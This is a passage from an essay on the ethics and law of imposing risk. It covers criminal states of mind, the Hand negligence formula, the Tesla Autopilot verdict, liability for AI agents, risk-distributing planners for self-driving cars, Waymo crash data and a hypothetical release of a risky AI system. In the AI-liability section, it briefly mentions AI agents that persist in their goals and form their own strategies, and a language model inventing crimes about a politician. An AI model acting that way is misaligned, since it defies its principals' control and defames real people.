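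## Recklessness and negligence in law

Courts consider who created a danger, what that person knew, and why they took the risk, so two people who expose others to the same chance of death can face very different charges.

### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. For a crime defined by a result, such as a death, they are:

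- *Purpose.* Causing the death is the person's "conscious object".
- *Knowledge.* She is aware that her conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.
- *Recklessness.* She "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it. Considering her purpose and the circumstances she knows about, this must be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- *Negligence.* She *should* be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and her failure to notice it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

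Proof of a more serious state of mind also proves the less serious ones. If a statute doesn't specify one, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk, and even a very large risk may be justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law based on the Code, quotes the example of a surgeon who isn't reckless in performing an operation that will probably kill the patient but is his only chance. Pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone for fun is reckless, though the chance of death is only one in six. To decide whether a risk is justifiable, a court therefore needs something like a comparison of expected harms and benefits. Unlike in an expected-value appraisal, this comparison doesn't settle how serious the crime is.

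### One brick, five verdicts

If a builder drops a brick from a roof and kills a man below, the charge under the Code's homicide rules depends on the builder's state of mind.

| What he knew, and why he dropped it | State of mind | Crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He saw the man and wanted him dead | Purpose | Murder |
| He saw the man, knew the brick would kill him, and just wanted to be rid of it | Knowledge | Murder |
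| He knew people often walked there, but didn't bother to look | Recklessness | Manslaughter |
| The street was busy, but it never occurred to him that anyone might be below | Negligence | Negligent homicide |
| He had fenced off the pavement, and the man had climbed in unseen | None of the four | None |

(Recklessness that shows "extreme indifference" to human life also counts as murder.)

Expected value explains part of this grading, since a death was much more likely, given the evidence, in the second row than in the last. But a person can act with the purpose of killing however small the chance of success. Hansson's brick comparison, with the odds made equal, is therefore an easy case for criminal lawyers. A man who aims the brick at someone and kills him is guilty of murder, however unlikely he was to hit, while one who kills by knowingly taking the same risk to avoid walking downstairs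 is normally guilty of manslaughter.

The difference remains if both bricks miss. The man who aimed has committed attempted murder, and the reckless man has committed a minor offence of endangerment. A negligent builder who hits nobody has usually committed no crime.

A consequentialist can explain some of this by the effects of punishment. A man who wants somebody dead will probably try again after a miss, so locking him up prevents more harm than locking up a careless man, which is a good reason to give him a longer sentence. But this doesn't explain why most people would still think the aimed throw was worse if the thrower died a moment later.

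### Failing to notice

The third and fourth builders differ only in whether they noticed the danger. English judges changed their minds about how much that matters. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords held that someone who created an obvious risk of damaging property was reckless even if he gave the risk no thought.

The rule produced a harsh result in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them burning under a plastic bin. They expected the papers to burn themselves out on the concrete. The fire spread to the shop and did about £1 million of damage, and a jury convicted the boys of arson because the risk would have been obvious to an adult. The House of Lords quashed the convictions and abandoned the *Caldwell* rule. For criminal damage, a person is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and taking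 that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about. Unlike the Model Penal Code, this test doesn't require the risk to be substantial or the deviation to be gross.

The subjective test gives the right result for the boys but handles callousness poorly. A builder who never thinks about pedestrians because he doesn't care about them seems no better than one who thinks of them and drops the brick anyway. Under the Code, the first builder is only negligent. Open Casebook explains that even negligence under the Code requires more than the ordinary carelessness that makes someone liable to pay compensation.

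Expected value doesn't obviously allow for negligence as a grade of fault between recklessness and innocence. The inattentive builder acted as badly as the reckless one if we calculate expected value from the evidence, but he did nothing wrong if we calculate it from his beliefs, because as far as he knew there was no danger. Criminal lawyers use the evidence to decide whether he was at fault, and his beliefs to decide how serious the fault was.

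### The Hand formula

In ordinary negligence cases, which decide who pays for an accident, the best-known test is based almost entirely on expected value. The test comes from a case that began in January 1944, when the crew of a tug called the *Carroll* adjusted the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who should have been looking after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have raised the alarm in time for the barge to be pumped out.

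In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He let P be the probability that the barge would break away, L the size of the resulting loss, and B the burden of adequate precautions. The owner was negligent if

B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand held that the owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours. P × L is an expected loss, though strictly it should include only the loss that the precaution would have prevented.

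*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives figures from a real case. In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey estimated for General Motors (GM) how much it would be worth to prevent deaths from fuel fires. His calculation implies about 55 deaths per 5 million cars, so P is 0.000011 per car. Ivey valued each death at $200,000. In a later lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, the victims' lawyers said that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank nine inches, for $8.59 per car.

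| Value of a death (L) | Expected loss per car (P × L) | Cost per car (B) | Negligent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 (Ivey) | $2.20 | $8.59 | No |
| $7 million (value of a statistical life, 2000 dollars) | $77 | $8.59 | Yes |

Moving the tank is worth its cost if a death is valued at more than about $781,000. Inflation explains part of the gap between the rows, but $7 million in 2000 was worth about $1.8 million in 1973, which still gives an expected loss of about $20 per car. Both rows also leave out burns that people survive, as all six victims in the Malibu case did. Including them would have favoured moving the tank even more strongly.

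### Does negligence law follow the formula?

Richard Posner, later a federal judge, argued in 1972 that the purpose of negligence law as a whole is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and precautions. If he was right, the law is already based on a consequentialist answer to the mixture appraisal problem, at least where money is concerned.

The American Law Institute's current summary of negligence law lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main considerations. But trial judges usually just tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and Hand himself admitted that his variables could hardly ever be measured. In England, Lord Reid held in *Bolton v Stone* (1951) that the difficulty of precautions was irrelevant. A cricket ball had hit a woman in the road outside the ground, and he found the club not liable because the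 risk was so small, but he said that a club that can't play somewhere without creating a substantial risk shouldn't play there at all.

Jurors don't seem to apply the formula either. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and found that they misapplied negligence rules, particularly when a loss was unlikely but very large. A sample of state judges made fewer errors. Hansson denies that people ought to be neutral about large, improbable losses, and if he is right, some of these answers may not have been errors.

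In *Reasonableness and Risk*, Keating (2025) defends a rights-based alternative. On his view, people matter in themselves, and not merely because of the welfare they experience. Safety is especially urgent because people need a reasonably intact body to be in charge of their own lives. He therefore rejects the assumption in Hand's formula that a dollar saved on precautions is interchangeable with a dollar's worth of expected injury.

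Keating also thinks risks are fair between people when they are *reciprocal*, meaning that each person imposes as much danger on the others as they impose on her. Drivers who obey the same speed limit meet this condition. But they would meet it at 100 miles an hour as well as at 55, so Keating adds that the risks must be worth running. People must stand to gain enough from driving to outweigh the danger to their lives. An ambulance may impose more danger than other vehicles because its journeys are so important. Keating's view is very close to Hansson's equitable system for risk-taking.

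Reciprocity also does not settle what to do when one party imposes more risk than the other. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), where a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, the English courts made the reservoir's owner pay even though he had not been careless. In *Losee v Buchanan* (1873), where a steam boiler exploded onto a neighbour's land, New York's highest court required proof of negligence because the neighbour was free to impose similar risks in return. Keating observes that the New York rule encourages people to "level up" the danger, while the English rule limits it.

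Felipe Jiménez thinks Keating treats law as an instrument for promoting people's interests, which is what Keating criticises economists for. Keating mostly accepts the description, but says that the law also has to make abstract duties definite. Everyone has a duty to drive safely, for example, but nobody can carry it out until a traffic code sets which side to drive on. Diego Papayannis objects that Keating's account of liability without fault turns compensation into a price, so that injuring someone is like eating a restaurant meal and paying the bill. Keating answers that harming someone matters morally even when the injurer took every reasonable care, and that such liability is a way of recognising this.

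A more basic difficulty is that once Keating asks whether a risk is worth running, he has to weigh safety against convenience, and the term "urgent" doesn't specify how much safety should count. His approach does better with consent. In *Mohr v Williams* (1905), a surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, he found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He operated competently and reasonably believed he had the consent he needed. The court still held that he had wronged her, even though expected value favoured the operation.

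### Punishing the calculation

The jury in the Malibu case awarded the victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge soon cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion. The lawyers had heavily emphasized Ivey's memo. Jurors repeatedly said "they knew" after an earlier case about GM's trucks.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for such calculations. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, but chose not to. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. The participants then read standard legal instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages.

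| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cost–benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each death at $3 million, the road safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |

The company that put the highest value on its customers' lives received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor that jurors felt they had to exceed. In a follow-up study with 206 people, he added to the scenario that similar analyses had led the company to make other safety improvements. The share favouring punitive damages fell to 76% and the median award to $1 million. When the scenario said that a staff engineer had done the analysis and the company had ignored it, 89% favoured punitive damages and the median award was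 $3 million.

At $3 million per death, the redesign would have prevented $30 million of harm at a cost of $40 million, so the company was not negligent under Hand's formula. But Viscusi's own estimate of the value of a statistical life at about that time was $7 million, which raises the benefit to $70 million. At that value, the company was negligent and jurors who thought it careless were right, though punitive damages normally require something worse than carelessness.

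The experiment also varied what the company knew. A company that had done no analysis "did not believe" that the risk would be significant, while one that had done an analysis had counted the expected deaths and gone ahead. Anyone who thinks recklessness is worse than negligence has a reason to punish the second company more. That could explain the rise from $1 million to $3.5 million, but not the further rise to $10 million, since the company in the $10 million case knew no more than the one in the $3.5 million case. MacCoun argued in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the results should surprise nobody after the scandal over the Ford Pinto, which Ford had declined to make safer at a cost of $11 per car.

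Viscusi worries that companies will respond by not studying risks at all. He proposes that a company should be able to cite a properly done analysis in its defence, but that plaintiffs shouldn't be able to introduce the analysis as evidence. This would reduce the legal risk to companies of finding out how dangerous their products are. It would also keep jurors from seeing the best evidence of what a company knew, and that knowledge is what separates recklessness from negligence.

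### Knowing that somebody will die

"They knew" suggests a more serious charge than recklessness. If each of 5 million cars has a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire, and the fires are independent, the chance that nobody dies is practically zero. The manufacturer is as certain of a death as the builder who saw the man below, and the Code's definition of knowledge requires only practical certainty. Yet prosecutors don't charge carmakers with murder for selling ordinary cars. Legal scholars such as Kenneth Simons call knowledge like the manufacturer's *statistical knowledge*, in contrast to knowledge about a particular victim.

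The company could argue in its defence that each sale is a separate act with a tiny risk. But launching the model is also an act, and it is hard to see why a murder charge should depend on how finely we divide up what the company did. The same problem arose for the absolutist and the two skiers.

Another possible explanation is that nobody knows who the victims will be. The American Law Institute's current summary of tort law suggests something similar: certainty should count as intention only if the harm will fall on a particular person or on someone in a small, localised group. But anonymity can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a drug company learns that one pill in a batch of 5 million contains a lethal poison, and sells the batch anyway to save the cost of replacing it. Each customer's risk is only 1 in 5 million and the victim is anonymous, but many people would want a murder charge.

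The main difference between the poisoned pill and the car is that nothing justifies selling the pill. Drivers benefit greatly from cars and accept some danger, and no carmaker can remove every risk of fire. The Code makes justification part of the definition of recklessness but not of knowledge, probably because knowingly killing a particular person is so rarely justified. If statistical knowledge counted as knowledge, everyone who built a motorway or ran a large hospital would need a defence to murder. Treating these cases as recklessness lets a court ask whether the risk was justified.

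In the gas leak case, releasing the gas is practically certain to kill somebody, while the repairman has a 10% chance of survival. Under a literal reading of the Code, releasing the gas would therefore count as knowingly killing, and sending him in would count only as risking a death. If knowledge requires a particular victim or a small group, the 10,000 neighbours don't qualify, and both responses would be judged by whether the risk was justified. The Code doesn't specify whether fewer expected deaths would be enough to justify ordering him in.

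### Agents without intentions

These grades all depend on someone's state of mind, which is a problem when an AI system causes the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, fear that companies could escape liability by replacing employees with programs that can't intend anything. They propose holding the people who design and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, and using an AI agent instead of a human one would not lower anyone's duty of care.

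Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's states of mind mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats had some understanding of how threatening his messages were, because fear of prosecution might otherwise silence innocent speakers. An AI program has no such liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply a subjective test to it.

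Ayres and Balkin offer two methods. A court can presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or it can ask whether the people behind the program acted reasonably. The two methods can lead to very different verdicts. Suppose a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a politician. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Since developers can foresee that language models will make things up, the first method might make the developer liable for almost every such error. In this case, they choose the second method and treat the model like a product with a possible design defect. The developer must take reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing and updating, and warning users doesn't excuse a careless design.

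They say that they mean the AI systems of 2024. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents persist in pursuing goals and form their own strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. This would restore some of the distinctions that a pure standard of reasonable care gives up. But the developer is the one who pays, and a system's persistence doesn't show what its developer knew.

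### The Autopilot verdict

In a prominent American case about a partly automated car, jurors had to judge Tesla's state of mind as well as the car's design. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to pay attention. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

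In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reported. About $43 million was Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find intentional misconduct or gross negligence, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) explains. Florida's definition of gross negligence covers indifference to other people's safety as well as conscious disregard of it, so it applies to the callous builder whom the Model Penal Code treats as merely negligent.

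The plaintiffs said the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, used a camera to check that they were watching the road, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The pre-trial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) describes evidence that Tesla had been warned. Before the crash, federal accident investigators had called force on the steering wheel a poor measure of a driver's attention and recommended that Tesla develop a better one. In a Tesla survey, nearly 7% of respondents thought "Autopilot" meant that the car could drive itself. In a ruling quoted by Fortune (2025), Judge Beth Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life".

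Tesla appealed after Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the three safeguards weren't standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane would sometimes make a car stop unnecessarily and cause other accidents. This last point is a proper use of Hand's formula, since new dangers are part of the burden of a precaution. The brief is much less persuasive about limiting where Autopilot works, which several other manufacturers had already decided their own systems needed. Industry custom isn't a complete defence either. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

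The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. If Tesla remains liable, they want the punitive award cut to three times the compensation, or about $130 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

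## Machines that impose risks as they operate

The driver of the Tesla in Florida was supposed to watch the road, but a fully driverless car has to rank risky manoeuvres by itself. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* points out that programmers can decide in advance how such a car will distribute risk, whereas previously people could only judge a driver's split-second decision afterwards. To do so, they need a working answer to the mixture appraisal problem.

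Designers of machines that impose risks normally rely on expected value. They write an *objective function*, which scores how well each result achieves the machine's goals, and program or train the machine to maximise the expected score. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that designers have adopted this rule largely without asking on whose behalf the machine is choosing.

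### The moral proxy problem

Thoma calls a machine a *moral proxy* if it makes decisions on behalf of people and isn't morally responsible for those decisions. The moral proxy problem is to determine whether the machine is a proxy for its user, who would otherwise have made the choice herself, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of similar machines.

Suppose software at a rescue centre must send the centre's only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. If every life counts equally, the expected-value rule requires sending the team to the second accident, because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Her case is even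 stronger if the chance of saving the three is only 34%. The expected number saved is then 1.02, so the rule still requires the gamble.

Suppose a designer settles a hundred of these choices at once, and the results are independent. The safe policy saves 100 people. The risky policy, with a 50% chance of success each time, saves 150 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. The safe policy now looks far too cautious, because the designer, like the official in the town of 1,000, can be almost sure that the gambles will turn out well in total.

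The number of repetitions this takes depends on how much better the gamble is. If each gamble has a 34% chance of success, a hundred gambles have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people. A designer would need about 27,000 gambles to get the chance of saving fewer than one person per gamble, on average, below 1%, and few rescue services will ever face so many.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in lane because that rules out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes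 would kill more people over that many repetitions is only about 1 in 10,000.

Her guess about drivers is less convincing than her guess about rescue coordinators, because most surveys have found no special aversion to several people dying together. A driver who followed Buchak's rule would also stay in lane only if they were extremely cautious. Changing lanes is better even under the q^0.8 weighting, which was cautious enough to make Hansson's danger to fifty people the worse one.

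### Who has to decide

Thoma concludes that people must decide whose proxy each kind of machine is before they can work out how cautious it should be. Saying that users and designers share responsibility doesn't settle this, because the two perspectives can require different programs and the machine can run only one. She doesn't argue that either perspective is always right, since both have serious drawbacks.

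If the machine is a proxy for its user, it should have an adjustable risk setting, or at least a cautious default. Such machines would probably kill more people in total, and it seems unfair to blame the designers for those deaths. If the machine is a proxy for a designer or regulator, it will make some choices that its users would reject even after careful thought, and it seems unfair to blame the users for those choices. Governments and technology companies would also gain control over decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

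One of Thoma's arguments for the user's perspective is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so the authorities shouldn't impose one attitude on everybody. This is a good argument for software that invests its owner's savings, but a much weaker one for the lane change, because the people who might die are the person at the roadside and the two people in the other car. Letting the car's owner choose the setting would impose *her* attitude on them. A regulator can at least take everyone's attitude into account, so I think the regulator's perspective is better for cars.

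Thoma assumes that the repeated choices are independent, but cars that run the same software share its mistakes. Suppose the chance of a fatal crash is 0.1% only on average, because there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 0.05% and a 10% chance that the software misjudges approaching cars and the true figure is 0.55%. Changing lanes 100,000 times still kills 200 people on average, but now there is a 10% chance that it kills about 1,100, and more repetitions don't reduce that chance. The company would probably notice the deaths and correct the software long before then, but a regulator who is neutral about each separate lane change still has good reason to be cautious about errors that every car shares.

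### A planner that distributes risk

Thoma deliberately sets aside the question of how a machine should distribute danger among people, which is Hansson's main concern. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed software to do exactly that. The planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths, or trajectories, and estimates each road user's risk on each of them.
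2. It sorts the trajectories by validity. A trajectory that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* is available only if there is no valid alternative.
3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost for risk, travel time and comfort. If no trajectory is valid, only risk counts.
4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then starts again.

A person's risk is her expected harm from a collision, with harm measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues cite Hansson's 2013 book for this, a definition that Hansson criticises. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on anyone's age or sex. Mass matters because the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the combined change in speed.

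The risk cost has four terms, each with a weight.

- *Total risk* is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. On its own, it would rank trajectories by expected harm.
- *Equality* is the average difference between two road users' risks.
- *Worst-off protection* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. This is a version of maximin. Since harm is between 0 and 1, a higher γ makes the term smaller.
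- *Responsibility* subtracts part of the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to set the weights and the maximum acceptable risk by consensus, though they add that countries or even individuals might choose differently. They used equal weights in their tests.

Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist, with a 1% chance of a collision that does 0.6 of harm to the cyclist and none to anyone else. Or it can pass close to the other car, with a 1.5% chance of a collision that does 0.3 of harm to each car's only occupant. The example sets γ to 10 and leaves out responsibility.

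| | Close to the cyclist | Close to the other car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.0060 | 0 |
| Risk to the person in each car | 0 | 0.0045 |
| Total-risk term | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |
| Equality term | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Worst-off term | 0.0060 | 0.0000 |
| Cost at equal weights | 0.0120 | 0.0060 |

Expected harm alone favours passing close to the cyclist. The equality term exactly cancels that advantage, so the worst-off term determines the choice, and it favours the cyclist. Many people would agree with this result.

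But the worst-off term ignores probability. If the chance of hitting the cyclist fell from 1% to 0.01%, passing close to the cyclist would still carry a penalty of about 0.0061, so the planner would still steer towards the other car, even though doing so would then carry 150 times as much expected harm. A γ of 12 gives sensible results in both versions, but it is hard to see how a public consultation could settle on 12 rather than 10.

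The equality term can also make the planner increase one person's risk without helping anyone. Suppose only a passenger and a cyclist are involved, with risks of 0.001 and 0.006. The total-risk and equality terms add up to 0.0085. If another trajectory doubles the passenger's risk and leaves the cyclist's unchanged, they add up to 0.0080. If the terms have equal weight and nothing else differs, the planner chooses the second trajectory, which is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. Defenders of ex ante Pareto would have to reject this choice. With two road users, the planner avoids it only if the equality term has less than half the weight of the total-risk term.

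The responsibility term also needs a correction. It is meant to give less weight to the risk to someone who runs into the road, without making it good to endanger that person. But the preprint's formula divides total risk by the number of road users and doesn't do the same for this term, so taken literally, it could reward the car for endangering a careless pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues also admit that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

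In Hansson's gas leak case, the equal-weight formula, like ex ante prioritarianism, favours sending in the repairman when there are 10,000 neighbours to protect, but releasing the gas and spreading the risk when there are only a hundred. With a maximum acceptable risk of 1%, however, the planner would release the gas even on 10,000 neighbours, without comparing the harms of the two options, so Huemer's objection to thresholds applies here too.

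### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a "selfish" planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner that ignores risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their planner kept the car about as safe as the selfish one did and considerably reduced the risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced the most risk, because a collision hurts them more. When the researchers added up the harm from the simulated accidents, the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists mostly disappeared, perhaps because there were so few accidents.

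These results are weak evidence for the equality and worst-off terms. A planner that minimised only everyone's total expected harm would also protect cyclists better than a selfish one, and Geisslinger and colleagues didn't compare theirs with such a planner. They also switched off the responsibility term, because the other simulated road users don't react to the car.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier planner for estimating risk only from the car's own perspective. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may predict her path accurately while she does not know it is there. Their planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision from both the car's perspective and the other road user's, and can minimise the average of the two.

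In 683 simulated scenarios, averaging the two perspectives increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's perspective. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it put so much danger on the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to assign other road users' uncertainty by hand, and those road users again didn't react, so the improvement partly reflects these assumptions.

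The new planner measures danger better, but it has no separate terms for equality or the worst-off and mostly goes back to adding up expected harm. Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention an objection that some of the earlier planner's principles can conflict directly, as total risk and equality did in the overtaking example.

### The safety record

Germany's ethics code for automated driving, which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) quote, allows these systems to be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. The best evidence that a driverless service can meet this condition comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

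| Crashes that injured someone | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| All | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common, with about 3 instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is very probably at least 85%. Waymo doesn't give a separate comparison for deaths.

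Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently studied driverless crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. They read the reports of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's rate of crashes that met this standard was 68% below that of human drivers. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, respectively, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

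The improvement varies between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, while Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) names Austin as the exception. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The only larger reductions are for serious crashes in cities where Waymo had none. The two studies count different crashes, and Waymo adjusts the human crash figure for the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

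Neither study shows how much safer a sober, attentive driver would be in a robotaxi, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles* makes a related objection to Waymo's crash simulations, arguing that the policy choice is between self-driving cars and *future* human-driven cars, which could have safety technology that is already available but not yet common. Waymo's human figures also exclude freeways, and its count of its own crashes excludes those in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when it stops suddenly and two other cars collide behind it.

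### Who gains, and who is newly exposed?

*Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G* raises the question of whether fewer injuries would be acceptable if pedestrians became likelier victims than passengers. Waymo's record suggests that this hasn't happened, since pedestrians have benefited more than almost anyone. The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, so people in a robotaxi and in the vehicle behind it still benefit, but much less.

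*Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hansson, Belin and Lundgren, 2021) lists dangers that depend on how people respond to the cars. Pedestrians may step into the road because they trust the brakes, children travelling alone may not wear seat belts, and criminals may hack a car to make it crash. An expected-value calculation can include all of these dangers if somebody can estimate them. Past crash rates are a poor guide to the danger of hacking, because a single successful attack could affect a whole fleet after years without one.

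Some of their other concerns are not about the number of deaths. For example, traffic may become segregated by wealth if people can pay for faster passage. By Hansson's criterion, it would then matter whether pedestrians beside these roads get a fair share of the benefits, even if the roads are safer than before. A robotaxi company also doesn't share the physical danger its cars create. It risks money and its licence, whereas a reckless human driver risks her own life. This makes Keating's idea of reciprocal risk hard to apply, and gives regulators a stronger reason to insist on compensation and independent checks.

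None of this makes human driving easier to justify. Human drivers already endanger pedestrians who never drive, and on Waymo's figures a robotaxi is about 93% less likely per mile than a human driver to injure a pedestrian. Hansson and colleagues warn that a low tolerance for accidents by driverless cars could delay systems that would greatly reduce the danger. At Waymo's current rates, human drivers would have had about 840 more crashes causing injury over the same 271 million miles.

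## Releasing AI systems that put third parties at risk

Waymo's cars have crashed often enough that a regulator can use the crash record to estimate how much danger they add or remove. A company that releases a general-purpose AI model has no such record for the worst things the model might do, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, which could harm people who never used the model.

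### One release and a million people

In an invented case, 150 people in a population of a million will die of various illnesses unless a company releases a new AI system. The system would save all 150, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Nobody can tell who the 150 are.

| Method | Release | No release | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 150 | Release |
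| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | Release |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², each person's loss | 0.0002 of a life | 0.0003 of a life | Release |
| Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², total deaths | About 200 | 150 | No release |
| Extra harm for large accidents | About 1,200 | 150 | No release |

Buchak's rule gives two answers because the 150 deaths are certain for the population but only a risk for each person. For each person, squaring the probabilities roughly doubles the weight of both dangers, so their order stays the same. For an official who looks at the total, squaring doubles only the weight of the catastrophe, so she would block a release that all million people want, although she is as cautious as they are. In the town of 1,000, an equally cautious official made the opposite mistake and imposed gambles that everyone would have refused.

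In the last row, a planner counts an accident with d deaths as d^1.18 units of harm. This is about the least aversion to catastrophes that fits Hansson's preference for risking one death rather than fifty. The catastrophe here is so large that an exponent of 1.03 is enough for the planner to oppose release. The system prevents 50 expected deaths, so a cost–benefit analysis that values each death at $10 million favours release if the system costs less than $500 million.

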